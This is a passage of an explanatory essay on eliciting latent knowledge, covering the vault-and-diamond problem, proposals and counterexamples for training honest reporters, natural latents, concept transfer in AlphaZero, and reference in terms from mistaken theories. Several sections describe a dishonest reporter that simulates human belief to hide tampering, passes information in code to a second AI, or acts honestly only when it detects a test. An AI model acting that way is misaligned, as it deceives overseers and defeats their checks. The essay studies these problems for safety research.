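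A related proposal penalizes the reporter according to how much of the predictor's calculation it needs before it can answer. The translator can answer once the predictor has calculated that a robber took the diamond, but the simulator has to wait for the final video. The breaker imagines a robber who disables the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. At that point, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it is safe. A reporter that answers as soon as either matter is settled will answer before the translator does, and will say that the diamond is safe.

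Penalising inconsistency means looking for strange patterns across many answers. Suppose the vault normally has a 1 per cent chance of stopping a robber and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera so that everything looks fine. Sometimes the vault also reads one memory location repeatedly. People can see this but think it is irrelevant, whereas the predictor has learned that it raises the chance of tampering to 49 per cent. When it happens, the video shows a safe diamond about half the time, almost always because of tampering.

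The simulator interprets those videos as a person would, and treats a successful defence and tampering as equally likely explanations. It therefore reports each in about 25 per cent of cases but hardly ever reports both together, whereas they would coincide in about 6 per cent of cases if they were unrelated. The translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a successful defence in 1 per cent, and the two coincide about as often as they would by chance. People who didn't know what the memory reads did could still notice the odd pattern in the simulator's answers and penalise it.

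A dishonest reporter could work out which patterns people will check for and adjust its answers to remove them. The extra computation this takes may depend mainly on the person's network and the checks, so if the predictor is large enough, translation could still take more computation than this strategy. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from conclusive, and think that some consistency check may still favour the translator.

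The Alignment Research Center invited solutions from other people in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, with prizes for those that survived the counterexamples it had already published. One winner proposed penalising abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose that, over a series of thefts, the robber takes one second to raise the screen, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. What happens to the diamond barely changes from one theft to the next, but the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, an honest reporter's answers could also change abruptly, because a predictor might store facts as something like sentences. Adding the equivalent of "not" would then change its internal state only slightly but greatly change what that state represented.

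Another group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers helped a second AI do a task. But a dishonest reporter could pass information to the second AI in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people were unsure about. The centre found a counterexample to each main family of proposals, although some of the counterexamples depended on further pessimistic assumptions about what a dishonest reporter could compute.

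### When a model counts as knowing

All these counterexamples assume that the predictor knows the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list features that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave:

- The question is about something in the world, and its meaning is clear both in this case and in the training cases.
- The two answers are very different, as "in the vault" and "stolen" are.
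- The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The model can predict how people talk about it, even in hypothetical cases, and answers correctly when people can tell what happened.
- The facts about it affect how well the model does its main task.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably varies with those facts, and the model does better because it does.
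- In the case at hand, this feature makes the model's output fit the facts much better than it would if the answer it gave were true.

These conditions are not necessary, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot test whether an arbitrary model meets them. The condition about how people talk requires the model to understand human usage, but not to intend to defer to it. The conditions about computation resemble the function-based account of content.

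They also limit what a predictor can be said to know. If a screen hides the pedestal permanently and nobody ever discovers the theft, the video will be the same whether or not the robber takes the diamond. The predictor then doesn't need to work out which happened, and may not know. It does need to represent the screen in some way, so a reporter could still truthfully say that the camera is not showing the room, which would be enough to reject the plan.

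Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting answers to questions that people already understand and whose right answers would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was going on. One of their examples is an AI that describes the world in terms of physical fields and has no concept of a chair. Someone asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If nothing has happened to the chair, the AI should say yes. If somebody has secretly replaced the chair with a copy, it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because it has been there all along. That explanation is false even if philosophers disagree about how many parts of a chair can be replaced before it becomes a different chair.

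The restriction excludes some of the hardest questions about reference. If assayers would disagree about whether to call a batch of metal "gold" even after seeing evidence of its unusual structure, neither "yes" nor "no" is clearly a mistake. A brass bar plated well enough to fool them would be a suitable case, because they would all agree it was brass once someone cut it open. The restriction also excludes most questions framed in terms of a mistaken theory, such as the miasma theory of disease.

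Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers might be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people alive and free to learn, people can leave harder questions to their wiser future selves. But people can change for the worse without anything seeming wrong to them. For example, someone might watch an advertisement designed to alter their values over the next five years. A narrow reporter could truthfully say that the viewer was safe and well, and would not have to mention the effect. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with manipulation separately, by comparing the many versions of a person that could have resulted from equally acceptable choices, but they describe this as a rough idea.

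### Where the research stands

In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 per cent that ELK has a solution that works in every case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center has since moved to a more basic problem. Its *Competing with sampling* explains that the goal in 2025 became to understand a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. Tests on sample inputs can miss a model that is honest only when it detects a test. The centre wants instead to estimate a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, without assuming that untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

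If researchers could explain why a model normally does well, they might also be able to tell when it does well for the wrong reason. They could then distinguish a video that shows a diamond because one is there from a video that shows one because a screen in front of the camera displays it. The Alignment Research Center calls this mechanistic anomaly detection, and it is the part of the centre's current programme closest to the original vault problem. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the centre has mostly set this work aside for now, and that nobody has yet stated the hope as a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

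Christiano returned to lead the centre in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks the behaviour of neural networks very likely has good explanations, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the networks.

Other researchers have tried to do without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a model on labels the model generates itself. The experimenters tested it on guessing the gender of a blog's author, which models could already do much better than people. Methods that relied on weak human labels did not bring out the models' full ability at this. But the self-labeling method did no better than chance when the experimenters defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun,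 because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem pointed to their private rule.

That failure is harmless, but it shows that the method can only find concepts already prominent in the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain features that are more prominent to a model than truth and that people cannot detect. What an expert would say could plausibly be such a feature, since it usually matches the truth and much of the training text records it.

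Another approach keeps the flawed labels but tells the model about their flaws. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attached a description of the evaluator to each training example. When they later used the model, they described a better evaluator than any in the training data.

In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user had added two single-digit numbers correctly. Pointing out a wrong sum always earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. A model that didn't know the evaluator's suggestibility would earn the same on average either way. Harris and colleagues stated the suggestibility in each training prompt, as a percentage between 33 and 100, and then tested the model with a value of 0. It agreed with 21.6 per cent of wrong sums, compared with 47.9 per cent for a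 model trained without this information. Shuffling the percentages so that they no longer matched the rewards removed the benefit. The results varied widely, and in three of the nine runs training did not overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

In their other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted writing labelled with its slant, then asked it for unbiased answers. The model was even-handed 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for one trained without labels. The model had scored 82 per cent before training, so the labels prevented just under half of the drop.

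In the vault case, this method would extend the sequence of teachers. Some training labels might describe an evaluator who saw only the video, and others one who had also operated the machinery. In use, the label would describe an evaluator who knew everything that had happened. A model that took this label literally would have to simulate someone who could not be fooled, and its best guess at that person's answers would match a direct translator's. But no such evaluator scored the model in training. Harris and colleagues accept that a model might treat the label as a clue to the evaluators who did score it, and fail to generalise to one who exists only in a label. It might then answer as the best-informed of its actual teachers would.

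Their experiments do not settle which of these would happen, because people can check single-digit sums and judge political balance for themselves. A closer test would use questions that a model can answer better than its evaluators can, such as the one about blog authors, and keep the true answers out of training.

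## Which translation of the model's concepts is the right one

If training did produce a direct translator, which puts the predictor's own conclusions into human terms, the translator would need a dictionary that pairs words with states inside the predictor. An argument from logic shows that for almost any set of human answers, right or wrong, some dictionary makes all of them true. The training labels therefore do little to determine which dictionary the translator learns.

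### A swap in the vault

In a hypothetical vault, there is a diamond on a pedestal, a glass copy in a drawer and a key on a hook. A thief secretly swaps the diamond and the copy. The predictor represents the swap, but the person who labels the training answers hasn't noticed it. The intended dictionary pairs "diamond" with the predictor's state for the diamond and "copy" with its state for the copy. Another dictionary reverses these pairings.

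| Labeller's answer | Intended dictionary | Reversed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on the pedestal | False | True |
| The copy is in the drawer | False | True |
| The key is on the hook | True | True |

A translator with the reversed dictionary gets a perfect score. It is also honest in the sense that it never changes the predictor's conclusions. When the predictor concludes that the glass copy is on the pedestal, the translator words this as "The diamond is on the pedestal". Rewarding honesty would therefore not correct it. The predictor also has no way to correct the translation, whereas a human speaker of another language could object that he meant something else.

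There are six ways to pair the three nouns with the three objects, and six ways to pair the three descriptions of places with the three places, which makes 36 dictionaries. For each pairing of the nouns, exactly one pairing of the places makes all three answers true, so six dictionaries fit the labels perfectly. The intended one is not among them. If the thief had never come and the labels were correct, six would still fit, including the intended one, but the three answers would not distinguish it from the other five. Putnam used permutations like these in the 1980s to argue that the truth of our sentences can't by itself fix what our words refer to.

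The problem gets worse as the predictor grows, because a larger network has more states to pair with words. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians know how to construct one.

More labels help up to a point. The reversed dictionary gives wrong answers on any day without a theft, so it fails if the translator must use the same dictionary every day. A penalty on complexity should remove many of the stranger dictionaries. But if the predictor has a model of people, one simple dictionary fits every label, including the mistaken ones. It pairs "The diamond is on the pedestal" with the part of the predictor's state that represents what people believe about the diamond. A translator that uses this dictionary reports the predictor's conclusions unaltered, but these are conclusions about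 what people believe, so its answers match a human simulator's.

### What the model believes and what is so

Someone who asks about the diamond may want to know what the predictor believes or where the diamond actually is. A report of the predictor's belief can be accurate even if the belief is false, while a report of the diamond's location is accurate only if the diamond is there. The two reports agree whenever the predictor is right. When it is wrong, an accurate report of the location contradicts the predictor's belief and so doesn't reveal what the predictor believed.

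Researchers have good reason to aim for belief reports. A reporter that always told the truth would have to investigate the vault for itself, so building one would amount to automating science. People would then need to translate that reporter's concepts too, and check its conclusions. Belief reports are also enough for some purposes, such as finding out whether a system is deliberately choosing plans that fool people. A buyer of gold wants the truth about the metal, but if a model knows more than every assayer, its honest opinion is the best evidence the buyer can get.

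A faithful belief report can still leave out something important. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covered two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a collector of that time owned some jadeite, a process in the vault turned it into nephrite, and the predictor could tell the difference. If the collector asked whether there was still jade in the vault, "yes" would be the right answer as the collector uses the word. A better reporter would add that this answer leaves out a difference the collector has no word for. But the reporter would be wrong to start using "jade" for jadeite alone, as later mineralogists might, because the collector would hear "no" and conclude that somebody had stolen the stone.

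### Watching the concepts form

A network's training history can be evidence about a dictionary, alongside labels on finished answers. A diagram of the solar system with its labels erased could pass for an old diagram of an atom. The pattern of circles fits both, so we would need the drawing's history to tell which it depicts. The view that names refer through their causal history suggests treating networks similarly, by tracing each internal term from the point in training at which it first appears.

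This is more practical than it sounds because developers control the order of the training data. If the next batch consists of pictures of diamonds, a new state that forms during that batch is probably about diamonds. Specialists in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, could record what each state seemed to represent and revise the record as training continued. Developers could then train the reporter to imitate the specialists' readings, giving it the network's current and earlier states along with the reporter's own earlier interpretations. In the vault, a state that formed before the predictor had encountered any glass copies would be a poor match for the word "copy".

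The reporter would learn the specialists' systematic mistakes along with their skills. These would at least be mistakes about the predictor rather than the vault, so training would favour a reporter that attends to the network's structure. A harder problem is that a state can acquire a new function later in training, as feathers did when animals began to fly. The method also works best for concepts that form while people still understand what the model is learning, but the states that matter most in the inversion form later, when the model starts to learn things no specialist would recognise.

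### Contents that no human words express

The permutation argument implies that too many dictionaries fit. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider the opposite possibility, that no dictionary fits because an AI system has contents that human language can't express.

In one of their examples, lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. Researchers give a system medical records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and much else. It identifies a crucial factor and points to some of the places where it shows up: certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor could be a disease that nobody has named. But it might fit none of our existing categories, such as disease or violence, and people would struggle even to say what sort of thing they were looking for.

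People would at least know that this system was sorting things by whether they had the factor. Cappelen and Dever also imagine an AI that makes maps and keeps redesigning its own methods, until its maps mix spatial, temporal and political relations and nobody can recognise them as maps. Output in English could also have alien content. If a system prints "Lucie is high risk", those words could mean something different from what they mean when we use them.

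Some philosophers, following W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, would reply that translation is always possible. On their approach, an interpreter looks for the reading that makes the best sense of what a speaker does. Cappelen and Dever answer that an interpreter may find no human category that sorts things as the system does. The method also needs beliefs, desires or rational action to interpret, and an AI might have none.

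Cappelen and Dever also argue that the metasemantics of AI, the account of why its states have the contents they do, could differ from ours. Human names refer partly through their history because people treat that history as decisive, and people could have behaved differently. For GPT-3, they suggest, content might be fixed partly by how the Common Crawl archive extracted and stored the web text used in its training. But some proposals should be rejected, such as a metasemantics for rocks on which a pet rock says it is snowing because of where its quartz crystals lie. Cappelen and Dever require that the proposed facts could make sense of the work that contents do, such as explaining actions and showing whether they were reasonable. This test excludes the rock, but it is vague about systems that do only some of this work.

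Even if translation failed, people would have two other options. One is to match each alien content with a human one that plays a similar role. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in meaning, but a listener who swaps one for the other will usually get by. The other option is to acquire the alien content. We could define "gloobish" as "has whatever feature the AI picks out when its red light flashes", but we would learn nothing about the feature from that definition. We would want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, because we use the word for whatever the AI uses its signal for. Cappelen and Dever call this metasemantic deference. People would defer to the AI as a buyer of gold rings defers to chemists.

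They doubt that this would be easy, partly because deferring to something may require respecting it as a source of knowledge. That requirement seems too strict, since Luke could borrow the name "Peano" from an article without having any opinion of its author. A more serious difficulty is that someone who borrowed "gloobish" in this way could refer to the feature but would understand it no better than Putnam understood elms.

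These examples are imaginary, so they show at most that alien contents are possible. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that a network's concepts could in principle differ so much from a person's that no faithful mapping exists. But it argues that this is unlikely, because researchers who look inside current networks keep finding structure that people can recognise.

### Conditions for a guaranteed translation

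Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that, under certain conditions, one agent's concept must be a function of another agent's concepts, however unfamiliar those are. They represent concepts as latent variables, which are quantities that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, as a physicist uses temperature to explain the behaviour of a gas.

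Suppose a person and a model both make predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe there. They may explain these observations with completely different latent variables. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the two parts carry no further information about each other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
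- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Anyone can measure it from either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the detailed state of the other.

The central theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. A mediating variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes any redundant variable, because X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so the mediating variable must determine it too. If a person's concept is a natural latent and the model's variables fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂, the concept is therefore a function of those variables.

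Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other concept comes with this guarantee. The model could use X₁ as its latent variable, because X₁ accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share. For the guarantee to hold, the person's concept must then be a function of X₁. The model could also use X₂, so the concept must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

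Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Let ε₁ be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given the model's variable M. Let ε₂ be the larger of the uncertainties about the person's concept C that remain after seeing X₁ alone or X₂ alone. Someone who knows M then has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about C.

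### Twenty thousand flips

Suppose X₁ is the first 10,000 flips of a coin and X₂ is the next 10,000, and before any flips the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent heads. Given the bias, the two halves are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Either half also estimates the bias with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, one half might show 60.3 per cent heads and the other 59.6 per cent.

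Suppose the model's variable is the exact bias and the person's concept is which side came up more often in the first half. The two halves have different majorities for only about 0.6 per cent of coins, almost all of them close to fair. Averaged over all coins, someone who has seen only the second half is left with about 0.0184 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Since ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is 0.0184, the theorem limits the uncertainty about the person's concept, given the model's variable, to about 0.037 bits. Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case with halves of 1,000 flips, where ε₂ is 0.058 and the limit is 0.12 bits.

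The result would be the same if the model stored the bias in a form that no statistician had used. Any variable that explained everything the halves had in common would almost determine which way the coin was biased.

The bias fits the definition of a natural latent less well, because neither half determines it exactly. Rounding it to the nearest 10 percentage points makes the halves agree more often, but then mediation fails, because knowing only that the bias is about 60 per cent does not explain why both halves show 63 per cent heads. The halves still share nearly two bits of information. A looser version of the conditions covers variables that the observations do not fully determine, but its guarantees are weaker. According to the online announcement of *Natural Latents*, a proof connecting the two versions had a fatal flaw.

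Exact natural latents are rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* describes the smallest variable that accounts for all the dependence between two observations, and the largest variable that each observation determines. An exact natural latent has to be both, but for most pairs of observations these are different variables. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* adds that one per cent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. How well the approximate theorem works therefore matters more than the exact case.

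### What the theorem leaves open

Wentworth and Lorell show that a translation exists, but people would still have to find it. Shared observations make this easier than one would expect from the permutation argument. If a person and a model can both see the flips, the person can apply the label "leans towards heads" to the model's state that goes with a majority of heads. The labeller in the vault can't check labels this way, because the diamond and its copy look the same.

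It is also uncertain whether the concepts people care about are natural latents. General concepts such as "dog" are good candidates. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses the example of two separate random samples of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs. Either sample gives a decent estimate of what dogs are generally like, and given those general properties, the dogs in one sample reveal little about those in the other. Facts about a particular situation can be harder to treat as natural latents. Two cameras in opposite corners of a room might each show what is in it, but if a thief puts a screen in front of both, neither feed shows whether the diamond is there. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, one participant pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors come nowhere near determining. ELK researchers most want a translator for these cases.

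A small average error can also hide such cases. If a thief succeeds on one night in 1,000, there are only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is in the vault on a given night. A translation within 0.037 bits, as in the coin example, could therefore contain no information about thefts.

The theorem also assumes that the person and the model make the same predictions, which is doubtful when the model knows more. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that nearly the same predictions may not be enough. For example, two agents might model a channel that carries a million-bit message. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion, so about 50 bits of evidence would turn either agent's view into the other's.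 That is tiny compared with the million bits in the message, yet the first agent's natural latent contains the whole message and the second's is empty.

The example is extreme, and a person and a model may never differ in quite this way. One way of constructing the latents also limits, though only loosely, how far apart they can be. The agents need to agree only about the two parts of the world in question. A metallurgist and a model could make the same predictions about ordinary gold rings while disagreeing about the batch that every assayer passes. The theorem would then apply to the metallurgist's concept of gold as applied to the rings, but would not guarantee a translation for the batch.

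Cappelen and Dever could accept the theorem without giving up alien content. Under the theorem, people can recover some of their own concepts from the model's, just as someone who knows a coin's exact bias can tell which side it favors. But knowing which side it favors isn't enough to work out the exact bias. Likewise, if the model has drawn distinctions that people have not, people would have to learn those distinctions.

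### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

Chess is a convenient test of whether experts can learn a stronger system's concepts, because programs have long been better than any human player. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it did not borrow its concepts from people as a language model might. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its internal activity. This is some evidence against the view that such a system's concepts are wholly alien, though AlphaZero and human players share the same rules and aim.

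In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They started from positions in which two late versions of the program preferred different moves. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. For each position, the researchers searched for a direction in the program's internal activity that was at least as strong at every step of the continuation it preferred as in the ones it rejected. They favoured directions that involved few of the network's units, and treated each direction as a candidate concept.

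To filter the candidates, they then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions, trained it on some examples of the concept, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could reconstruct each concept, and removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, judging that these were not clearly new to people.

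Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles took part in the experiment. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
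|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One of the concepts involved provoking a small weakness in the opponent's position in order to exploit it much later. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen straight away. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, which justifies a detour that seems to waste time. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two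 of four afterwards.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the study, also describes an unsuccessful attempt to teach a concept that involved valuing space on the board above extra pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent seemed able to keep an extra pawn. Some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else, perhaps because their older habits were stronger.

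The gains are encouraging but hard to interpret. The study had no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions might also have prompted the players to look for surprising moves in general, although Schut and colleagues point out that players at this level do so routinely. The researchers call the result a proof of concept. Choosing the same moves as AlphaZero doesn't show that a player has the same concept, since different concepts can lead a player to the same moves in all four positions.

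The filtering limits what the result implies about other concepts. It was meant to remove ideas that were already familiar and ideas that were useful in only one position, so the 97.6 per cent is not an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge lies beyond people. But it kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from a few examples, so the grandmasters would never have seen an idea too complicated to teach this way.

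The grandmasters learned some of the concepts from examples, without a translation into existing terms, which supports Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that people might learn an unfamiliar category this way. Schut and colleagues warn that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like old ones, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. The grandmasters could manage without one because they only had to choose a move, but someone who asks whether the diamond is safe needs an answer in words they already understand.

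## What to say in terms that rest on a mistaken theory

Sometimes the words a person understands belong to a theory that the AI system knows to be false. A direct translator then cannot express the system's knowledge exactly in those words, and it is unclear whether a plain "yes" or "no" would be honest.

### Ten sick guests

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while the people it works for blame miasma. Miasma was bad air that supposedly rose from marshes and rotting matter, and many doctors held it responsible for epidemics until late in the nineteenth century. Ten guests fall ill after a party. Their hosts have no other explanation for so many illnesses at once, so they ask the AI whether miasma was present.

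The researchers want the AI to say "yes". Something real makes guests fall ill together, and people have been responding to it whenever they spoke confidently of miasma, so the AI should call it "miasma". If a bioterrorist instead looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the hosts would see the same ten sick guests and again conclude that there had been miasma. The researchers want the AI to say "no" in this case, because the poisoner reproduced the familiar pattern only by coincidence.

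The two verdicts resemble Putnam's about water and its lookalike. If "miasma" refers to whatever causes the ordinary outbreaks, a lookalike outbreak with a different cause doesn't involve miasma. The comparison is loose, though, because ordinary samples of water share one structure, whereas people blamed miasma for flu, cholera and malaria, which come from a virus, a bacterium and a parasite. Christiano and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy.

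A human simulator would answer "yes" after both parties, because the hosts would say yes. A reporter that took "miasma" to mean only a poisonous vapour would answer "no" after both. Neither reporter would give the hosts any sign that the two parties differed.

Christiano and colleagues do not rely much on this case. People's idea of miasma is too vague to make any answer clearly wrong, so the case falls outside narrow elicitation and would never count, for them, as proof that a training method had failed. They consider what the AI should say to be a philosophical problem rather than a machine learning one.

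That is a sensible way to divide the research, but the hosts cannot divide their questions that way. To them, "Was there miasma?" is as straightforward as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" The AI has to respond to both, and only it knows that the question about miasma rests on a mistake.

Their example of the secretly replaced chair suggests avoiding the problem by asking how something came about rather than what to call it. The hosts could ask whether their guests fell ill for the same sort of reason as the guests at last winter's parties, and the AI could answer without taking a position on miasma. But the hosts have no reason to rephrase their question until somebody tells them that something is wrong with the word.

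### Priestley's air

Historians of science face the same difficulty when they read a superseded theory. The chemist Joseph Priestley believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. In 1774 he heated a red compound of mercury and collected the gas we call oxygen, in which a candle burned unusually brightly. He thought it was air that had lost its phlogiston and could therefore absorb more from the candle, so he called it "dephlogisticated air".

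If Priestley's term referred only to air that had lost its phlogiston, it referred to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. Then even his report that he had breathed the gas and felt well afterwards was not true. If the term always referred to oxygen, that report was true, but so many of his other statements relied on the theory of phlogiston that it seems too generous to treat them all as being about oxygen.

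The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed that different uses of "dephlogisticated air" refer to different things. Each use goes back to some event, such as an encounter with a sample or a decision to use the term for whatever fits a description. When Priestley reported breathing dephlogisticated air, his use went back to the gas he had collected, so he was speaking truly about oxygen. When he explained that dephlogisticated air is what remains once air has lost its phlogiston, his use went back to the description and referred to nothing. An interpreter decides between these readings by asking what best explains why the speaker used the term on that occasion.

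A model could apply this to its users. A host who says that last night's miasma has now reached his brother probably means whatever made the guests ill, but if he wants to drain a marsh before the miasma rises, he probably means a vapour.

But a single use can go back to both events. Suppose Priestley had written that a mouse lives longer in dephlogisticated air because this air absorbs more of the phlogiston the mouse breathes out. The term picks out the gas in the jar and is also part of his theoretical explanation. An interpreter could count the use as referring to oxygen because that makes part of the sentence true, but then the interpreter would be using their own chemistry to decide what Priestley meant. "Was there miasma at the party?" is a mixed case too, because the hosts want to know about whatever made their guests ill and also think it was a vapour. Kitcher's proposal therefore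 helps least with the question they asked.

One could also stop asking what the old terms referred to. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that phlogiston theory described some of the world's causal structure correctly. It allows that some of the theory's central terms referred, but denies that much depends on this. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, defends a theorem about cases where a new theory replaces an old one and both succeed in the same domain. Under certain conditions, the terms responsible for the old theory's success correspond, in that domain, to terms of the new one. For example, giving off phlogiston corresponds roughly to combining with oxygen.

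A direct translator could use a correspondence of this kind without deciding whether "phlogiston" or "miasma" refers. But the guarantee is limited, as it is with natural latents. Talk of miasma may correspond to talk of infection across ordinary outbreaks, but that is no reason to extend the correspondence to a poisoning, even if it looks like an ordinary outbreak to the hosts.

### Two quantities called mass

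Priestley's term seems to refer either to oxygen or to nothing. Newton's "mass" has the opposite problem, because relativity theory offers two quantities that it could refer to. A body's proper mass is the same at every speed. Its relativistic mass increases with speed according to the formula

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where m is the proper mass, v the body's speed and c the speed of light. Physicists have disagreed about whether the second quantity deserves the name. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, quotes a letter in which Einstein considered it improper to speak of M as the mass of a moving body.

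Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that there is no fact about which of the two Newtonians meant. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that their word partially referred to both. Field's definition of truth for such words has two parts:

- An interpretation partially fits a language if it assigns to each word something that the word partially denotes.
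- A sentence is true if it is true on every interpretation that partially fits, and false if it is false on every one. Otherwise it is neither true nor false.

Suppose a body with a proper mass of 1 kg moves past an observer at 0.6 of the speed of light. Its relativistic mass is 1 kg / √(1 − 0.6²) = 1 kg / 0.8 = 1.25 kg. A Newtonian makes the following statements.

| Statement | If "mass" is proper mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | On Field's definition |
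|---|---|---|---|
| The body's mass is more than 0.9 kg | True | True | True |
| The body's mass is 2 kg | False | False | False |
| The body's mass is 1 kg | True | False | Neither |
| A body's mass is the same at every speed | True | False | Neither |
| A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity | False | True | Neither |

The body's momentum is about 225 million kilogram-metres per second, which is its velocity multiplied by 1.25 kg. Multiplying the velocity by 1 kg gives only 180 million.

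Newtonians believed both of the last two statements in the table. Neither is false on Field's definition, but joining them with "and" gives a false statement, because no single quantity makes both true. This is an attractive feature of the definition, because it attributes the Newtonians' mistake to the assumption that one quantity fits both statements, rather than to either statement alone. Similarly, "The body's mass is either 1 kg or 1.25 kg" is true, although neither half of it is true.

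At everyday speeds the indeterminacy hardly matters. For a 1,000 kg car moving at 30 metres per second, the two masses differ by about five billionths of a gram, so "The car's mass is about 1,000 kg" is true on either interpretation.

The definition can also be applied to "miasma". Suppose the word partially denotes both germs that people catch from one another and whatever usually makes many people ill together. After a party where flu spread, "Miasma was present" is true on both interpretations, so it is true. After the poisoning, it is false on both, so it is false. These are the answers Christiano and colleagues wanted. If ten guests fell ill from a custard left out overnight, the sentence is neither true nor false. It is false on the first interpretation because the guests did not catch anything from one another, but true on the second because bad food is a common reason for people to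 fall ill together.

These results depend on the list of candidates. If we add foul-smelling air to the list, and the room smelled fresh on all three nights, the poisoning still gets "no", but neither the flu nor the custard gets "yes". Field's definition applies only after someone has decided whether foul air belongs on the list. That decision is easier for "mass", because both quantities fit most of what Newtonians believed and measured, while nothing fits most of what people believed about miasma.

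### The first aeroplane

Maher's *The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness* retells Mark Wilson's story of a community that has to choose between two candidates without realising it. Some Druids live on a remote island and have never seen an aircraft. When a bomber appears in the sky, they call it a great silver bird. They still call it a bird after they learn modern biology, and they adopt "aves" for the class that includes chickens. In another version, they first find the bomber on the ground, where its crew are using it as a shelter. They call it a house, and later say that some houses fly.

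In both versions the islanders apply their words to the bomber without hesitation, and their choice is consistent with everything they said before. Wilson concluded that, until the bomber arrived, there was no fact about whether "bird" applied to it.

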